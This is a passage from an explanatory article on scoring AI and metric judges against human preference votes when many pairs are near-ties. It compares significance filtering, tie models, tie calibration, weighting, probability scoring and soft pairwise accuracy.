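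The cut-off set by a significance test falls as the number of ratings grows. With 100 ratings per caption, the test keeps pairs with margins above 0.194, and with 1,000 it keeps pairs with margins above about 0.061. If the ten pairs had the same averages but 1,000 ratings per caption, the test would keep eight pairs instead of four, and X's 50-point lead would disappear. Two evaluators with crowds of different sizes who both drop pairs that are not significant may therefore be testing their judges on very different margins.

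To show that two captions are equally funny, an evaluator has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Failing a significance test does not do this, and most pairs that evaluators call ties are pairs whose order is unknown. If a margin of 0.10 matters, the usual method for ruling it out requires a 90% interval that lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. With 100 ratings per caption, the interval extends 0.16 points on each side of the observed margin, so even two identical averages would fail. No pair can pass with fewer than about 265 ratings per caption.

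When several people vote on each pair, an evaluator can instead filter the pairs by how much the voters agree. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured accuracy on MT-Bench only where the human judgments were unanimous, which kept 1,132 of 1,814 items. This gives reliable labels but removes over a third of the items, including every one on which people disagreed.

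### "Tie" as a third answer

If the crowd's verdict can be "A", "B" or "tie", an evaluator can give the judge the same three options and score it by the share of pairs on which it matches the crowd's verdict. Unlike a forced choice, this scoring rewards a judge for recognising that two items are about equally good.

The rule works best when people can also answer "tie". In the earlier example, nearly everyone found captions C and D mildly amusing, while captions E and F split the crowd between people who prefer puns and people who prefer deadpan jokes. Both pairs produced vote shares close to 50%. Given the option, the 92 people who rated C and D equally would presumably call them a tie, while nobody would do so for E and F. An evaluator who infers ties from small margins afterwards would label both pairs as ties.

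However, a judge can then score well without picking winners. Six of the ten pairs in the example are ties, so a judge that always answers "tie" scores 60%, as much as Y and more than X. It helps to report separately how often the judge is right when it declares a tie and when it picks a winner.

### Models that predict ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, because its two probabilities add up to 100%. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967. If A and B stand for the strengths of the two items, their formulas are

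P(A over B) = A / (A + θB)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)AB / [(A + θB)(θA + B)]

where θ (theta) is at least 1. The idea is that people notice a difference only when it is large enough. A person picks a winner if their impressions of the two items differ by more than the natural logarithm of θ, and otherwise declares a tie. When θ is 1, any difference is enough, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970:

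P(A over B) = A / (A + B + ν√(AB))

P(tie) = ν√(AB) / (A + B + ν√(AB))

Here ν (nu) sets how common ties are, and a value of zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. Among people who do choose, the odds in favour of A are exactly the ratio of A's strength to B's, as they would be without ties. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't keep this property.

In the next table, both models are set so that half of people call two equal items a tie, which requires θ = 3 and ν = 2. The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two items' strengths.

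| Gap | Rao–Kupper: better item, tie, worse item | Davidson: better item, tie, worse item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0%, 50.0%, 25.0% | 25.0%, 50.0%, 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5%, 41.5%, 10.9% | 38.7%, 47.0%, 14.3% |
| 2 | 71.1%, 24.6%, 4.3% | 53.4%, 39.3%, 7.2% |

The tie rate falls more slowly in Davidson's model. An evaluator with enough three-way votes can fit both models and see which predicts the tie rates better. Either may fail on a mixed collection, because each uses one value of its tie parameter, θ or ν, for every pair. Neither could match both the 92% tie rate between C and D and the absence of ties between E and F.

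The choice of model also determines whether discarding ties distorts the estimated gap. The estimate from the remaining votes is still correct under Davidson's model but too large under Rao and Kupper's. For example, at a true gap of 1 under Rao and Kupper's model, votes for the better item outnumber votes for the worse one by 4.35 to 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a gap of 1.47.

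Forcing people to choose has the opposite effect. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people follow Rao and Kupper's model and choose at random when they see no difference. It proves that a reward model trained on those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula will underestimate the gap. With θ = 3, the reward model estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.77.

### Tie calibration

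Some judges almost never produce ties because they score to many decimal places, while others use a few round numbers and tie often. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) presents a way to compare the two kinds fairly. The paper studies machine translation, where experts score translations by counting errors. Two translations without errors get the same score, so exact ties are common. In the English–German data from 2022, 53% of pairs were tied.

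The older correlation measures in that field gave no credit for predicting these ties. In one example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A judge that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 makes one mistake in 15 pairs. Another judge scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, inventing an order among four equal translations. Three of the older measures gave the second judge a perfect score and the first only 0.78. Deutsch and colleagues proposed

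accuracy = (pairs that the judge and people order the same way + pairs that both call ties) / all pairs

which gives the first judge 93% and the second 60%.

Tie calibration then gives each judge its own threshold. It tries every possible threshold, treats any two scores closer than that as a tie, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In the ten-pair example, the best threshold for X counts probabilities between about 28% and 72% as ties. X then matches the crowd on all ten pairs, because its confident answers are all on the wide pairs. Y's best range is about 41% to 59%, which gives Y an accuracy of 80%. Without calibration, Y led by 20 points, because X's probabilities were all too far from 50% to count as ties.

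Calibration doesn't remove the advantage of always answering "tie". On the 2022 English–German data, the best of 17 judges scored 60.5%, and a dummy judge that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, the same as the weakest of the 17. A score of 58% on such a test is therefore better than it looks, and readers need to see the dummy's score next to it.

The thresholds also may not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English translation, Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on the 2021 data did not suit the 2022 data, and vice versa. They suspect this was because the tie rates differed, with 23% of pairs tied in one year and 41% in the other. They set the thresholds on the test data itself and argue that this is fair when every judge gets the same treatment. That is reasonable with more than 100,000 pairs, but with ten or a few hundred, a threshold chosen this way can fit chance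 patterns in the data. An evaluator with so few pairs should choose the threshold on separate ones.

For captions, the evaluator also has to decide how close two crowd averages must be to count as a tie, since averages of hundreds of ratings are seldom identical. Tie calibration adjusts only the judge's threshold for ties, so the evaluator still has to choose the threshold for the crowd.

### Half credit, and ties made by the judge

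An evaluator can give half credit either when the judge declares a tie or when the crowd does. In the ten-pair example, half credit for the judge's ties puts Y ahead by 5 percentage points, because Y is unsure about two pairs that it would have got wrong. If the crowd's ties earn half credit instead, X leads by 20 percentage points, because both judges then get three points for the six closest pairs whatever they answer. This second method is a milder form of dropping the close pairs. It keeps the judges in the same order as on the wide pairs, but pulls both scores towards 50%.

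Giving half a point for a judge's tie makes sense if someone will break the tie at random, since a coin flip is right half the time. Wang and colleagues use this rule. Ignoring the judge's ties instead lets the judge choose which pairs count towards its score. Y would then score 80%, because it was right on four of the five pairs where it picked a winner. Counting the ties as errors is no better. One of the older translation measures did this, and Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking a judge's ties at random raised the judge's correlation from −0.46 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information.

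Language models often give items the same score when they score them one at a time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. Its accuracy was 67.6% on the pairs it did not tie, but 55.2% over all pairs when ties got half credit. Using these scores to pick the best of the four answers would have achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over random ones.

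Single scoring seems to miss a preference in many of those ties. In a separate sample of 7,000 pairs, single scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly produced ties on 3.9%. Direct comparison matched the reference labels on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where single scores tied but the labels favored one answer. With half credit for ties, it raised accuracy on the full sample from 60.5% to 80.6%. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both figures.

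These results may be weak evidence about human taste. Landesberg used reference scores that came with the dataset and did not check them against people's votes. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, analysed a smaller public sample from a related project in which the reference scores came from GPT-5. If Landesberg's did too, the experiment partly compared GPT-5 with itself.

An evaluator can also recover some hidden preferences, with less work, by using the probabilities a language model assigns to every score it could give. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, but Wang and colleagues averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs from RewardBench. The averages picked the better answer on 72% of those pairs, and overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%.

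But a judge may also declare a tie because two answers are about equally good. In Sood's sample, a judge compared a system's answers with those of three other systems. It declared a tie on 12 of 14 pairs when the other system was a copy of the first, and on 2 of 20 when the other system was deliberately unhelpful. Forcing a choice between the copies' answers would mostly have added noise. Evaluators can distinguish these ties from failures to express a preference by comparing the judge's tie rates on near-ties and on pairs with wide margins. Ties on pairs with wide margins suggest that the scale is too coarse or the judge too weak.

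### Weighting pairs by margin

Instead of deciding which pairs to keep, the evaluator can let each pair count in proportion to its margin:

weighted accuracy = sum of the margins of the pairs the judge gets right / sum of all margins

If errors are weighted in proportion to the margin, a mistake on a pair with a margin of 0.60 counts 30 times as much as one on a pair with a margin of 0.02. This suits a judge whose users mainly want to avoid choosing something much worse. It also follows Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on wide pairs do more damage to a ranking.

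Weighting can let a few wide pairs dominate the result. The widest pair in the example supplies 27% of the total weight, and the score varies about as much as ordinary accuracy would on six pairs. Y loses more by misjudging that pair than it gains from the five closest pairs it judged correctly. Weighting also makes a score harder to interpret, because a score of 83% no longer means that the judge was right on 83% of the pairs.

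If the only concern is wrong labels, an evaluator can weight each pair by 1 − 2e, where e is the chance that the label is wrong. This weight is close to zero for near-ties and levels off at 1 for wide margins. Weighting by the margin itself would be wrong here, because a label is almost certainly correct once the margin reaches three or four standard errors, so a pair with a margin of 0.60 is hardly more reliable than one with 0.35. With the 1 − 2e weights, and with the observed margins treated as true, X scores 69% and Y scores 62%.

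Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, used weights when they had very little human data. They compared language-model judges by how well each ranked six models that explain old COBOL programs. People had scored 25 explanations from most of the models. The researchers called two models tied if their average scores differed by less than a sixth of the typical standard deviation, then used the individual raters' preferences to try to break the tie. In one case the raters favoured one model by 56% to 44%, so a judge that reversed this order lost 0.12 of a point instead of a full point.

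That treatment of close results is sensible, but the method has two odd features. Its threshold of a sixth of a standard deviation is only about 0.6 standard errors of the difference, assuming the 25 scores per model are independent, so many differences above it could still be due to chance. A judge also loses a full point, the maximum, for preferring either model when people are split exactly evenly, but almost nothing for reversing a 51–49 preference.

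### Scoring probabilities against vote shares

A judge that states probabilities can show that it considers a pair close without having to declare a tie. The Brier score measures the squared error. If the judge gives the labelled item a probability p, a voter who chose that item adds (1 − p)² and a voter who chose the other adds p². When a share q of voters chose the labelled item, the average is

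(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on the voters, so it is the same for every judge, and the results table above leaves it out. Log loss uses logarithms instead:

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Both are lowest when p equals q. On a pair that splits people 52 to 48, the best answer is 52%, and a judge gains little by being on the right side of 50%. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy instead rewards naming a winner whenever the judge is more than 50% sure. When squared error is measured against a definite winner, naming one with full confidence beats answering 50% only if the judge is more than 75% sure.

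Neither the Brier score nor log loss needs a margin cut-off, and both work with few voters. Chance variation in a small group's vote share raises every judge's expected Brier score by the same amount and doesn't change their expected log loss, provided the judges did not learn from those votes. Even one vote per pair allows a fair comparison, although a precise result then requires more pairs.

Log loss penalizes extreme confidence much more than the Brier score does. If 60% of people prefer an item, raising the judge's probability from 90% to 99% increases the log loss from 0.98 to 1.85, while the full Brier score rises only from 0.33 to 0.39. If the judge gives a probability of 100% and even one voter disagrees, its log loss is infinite.

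These scores test a judge's ability both to pick the better item and to predict how many people will agree. In the example, X loses to Y because it is overconfident, giving a probability of 90% when 65% of people agree. A judge that always gives 50% would beat both, with a Brier score of 0.005 and a log loss of 0.693. But if both judges' probabilities move three quarters of the way towards 50%, X wins, with a Brier score of 0.0015 to Y's 0.0047. An evaluator who can correct a judge's confidence should do so, using separate pairs, before comparing scores, unless they will use the probabilities uncorrected.

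The improvement over constant guessing can be small. In Sood's analysis, a fitted formula converted the judge's score differences into probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.223, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The judge's accuracy was 73.6% on the pairs it did not tie.

### Comparing whole rankings

If the test covers every pair in a set of items, the evaluator can compare the judge's ranking with the crowd's. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is twice the pair accuracy minus 1 when there are no ties, so near-ties affect it in the same way as accuracy. Spearman's correlation hardly changes when two neighbours swap places, but it relies on ranks, and two captions 50 places apart in a crowded part of the ranking may have almost the same average. Pearson's correlation avoids this problem by using the averages themselves, but one extreme item can dominate it. In an example from Deutsch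 and colleagues, adding a single distant point raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

The ten invented pairs have no overall ranking because no caption appears twice. Ranking measures are most useful for comparing systems. Each system's score is an average over many items, so most near-ties between individual items cancel out, although the systems themselves can still be nearly tied.

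WMT, the annual machine translation conference, has scored the automatic judges in its contest in several ways. It used Spearman's correlation until 2013, Pearson's from 2014 and pair accuracy from 2021, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). Pair accuracy stopped extreme systems from distorting the scores, but it again treated an error on two nearly equal systems like any other.

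Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the evaluator shuffles which system produced which translation many times and counts how often chance gives the first system at least as large a lead as the real one. The result, p, is near 0 when the first system is clearly better, near 1 when it is clearly worse and about 0.5 when the two are level. The evaluator calculates p once from the human scores and once from the judge's, then averages

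1 − |p from people − p from the judge|

over all pairs of systems. A judge gets full credit only if it is as sure as the people were.

On six sets of WMT data, soft pairwise accuracy produced an average of 31% more statistically significant differences between judges than pair accuracy did. It also broke artificial ties. On one set, pair accuracy gave 21 judges only 11 different scores, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each judge a different score. Its results also changed less when the researchers removed some of the systems. These findings show that the measure is steadier, which is a good reason to prefer it, but they don't show that it picks better judges.

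The measure can score a judge that disagrees with people above one that agrees. Suppose p is 0.30 for people, which means they lean towards the first system. A judge with a p of 0.01 agrees with them, is very sure, and scores 0.71. A judge with a p of 0.55 leans slightly towards the second system and scores 0.75. If people were unsure only because they rated few translations, the confident judge may have had better evidence. If more ratings brought people's p down almost to 0, the confident judge would score about 0.99 and the other about 0.45.

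WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy for comparing systems in 2024. It used the measure again in 2025, together with tie-calibrated accuracy for individual passages, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). Large language models led on the first measure, while three older methods that compare a translation with a human reference led on the second. The second result surprised the organisers, who had not fully explained it.

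WMT (2026) plans to compare judges with people on both passages and whole systems, but its task page does not name the measures. Its annotators now see three systems' translations at once, mark the errors and give each translation a score out of 100, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. This lets them compare translations directly and record how large the differences are. A related contest for speech translation, IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems but a version of Kendall's tau for individual passages. That version is one of the measures that Deutsch and colleagues criticised for how they handle ties.

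### Matching the rule to the purpose

An evaluator choosing a judge should test it on pairs that resemble the choices it will face. If the judge will pick the best of several similar drafts, the test needs many close pairs. Accuracy with forced choices, or with half credit for the judge's ties, shows how often it will pick the better draft. Weighted accuracy is a better measure of how much quality will be lost through its mistakes. If the judge only has to filter out poor entries, accuracy on pairs with wide margins matters most, and dropping near-ties from the test does little harm.

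When the goal is to rank systems, the judge's accuracy on single items is a poor guide, because many small errors can cancel out. The evaluator should check whether the judge puts whole systems in the right order, using soft pairwise accuracy or a similar measure that gives little weight to reversing two systems of about equal quality. People's verdicts on systems also depend on how ties are counted, as Lee's comparison of tie rules illustrates, so the evaluator should apply the same rule to both the judge and the people.

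Near-ties are useful examples for training a reward model if the training data record them as near-ties. Recording a 52% vote share as "A is better" teaches the model a preference that hardly exists. The developer can train on vote shares with log loss, or let annotators answer "tie" and use Rao and Kupper's formulas. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with ties did better than models trained without them, although language models supplied the tie labels because human ones were scarce. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained translation judges to predict both the size and direction of the difference between two human scores. These judges did better than closely matched ones that scored one translation at a time.

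### What to report

Readers can work out the effect of near-ties for themselves if the evaluator publishes the following:

- Accuracy in each margin band, with the number of pairs and a 95% interval. For 200 independent pairs and an accuracy of 63%, the interval is about 7 points either way. It is wider if pairs share items.
- The number of ratings per item, including the minimum and the median, and whether the ratings came from adaptive sampling.
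- The noise ceiling for the whole test and for each band, with the method used to estimate it. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommended an upper bound of this kind for translation judges, since none can be expected to match noisy human verdicts perfectly. In the ten-pair example the ceiling is about 87% overall but 79% for the six closest pairs.
- The tie rule and any thresholds, fixed before anyone sees the judges' scores. An evaluator who chose a rule afterwards could make either X or Y the winner.
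- The judge's own tie rate in each band, and how the score treats those ties.
- Results with and without near-ties. For X these are 60% and 100%, and for Y they are 70% and 50%.
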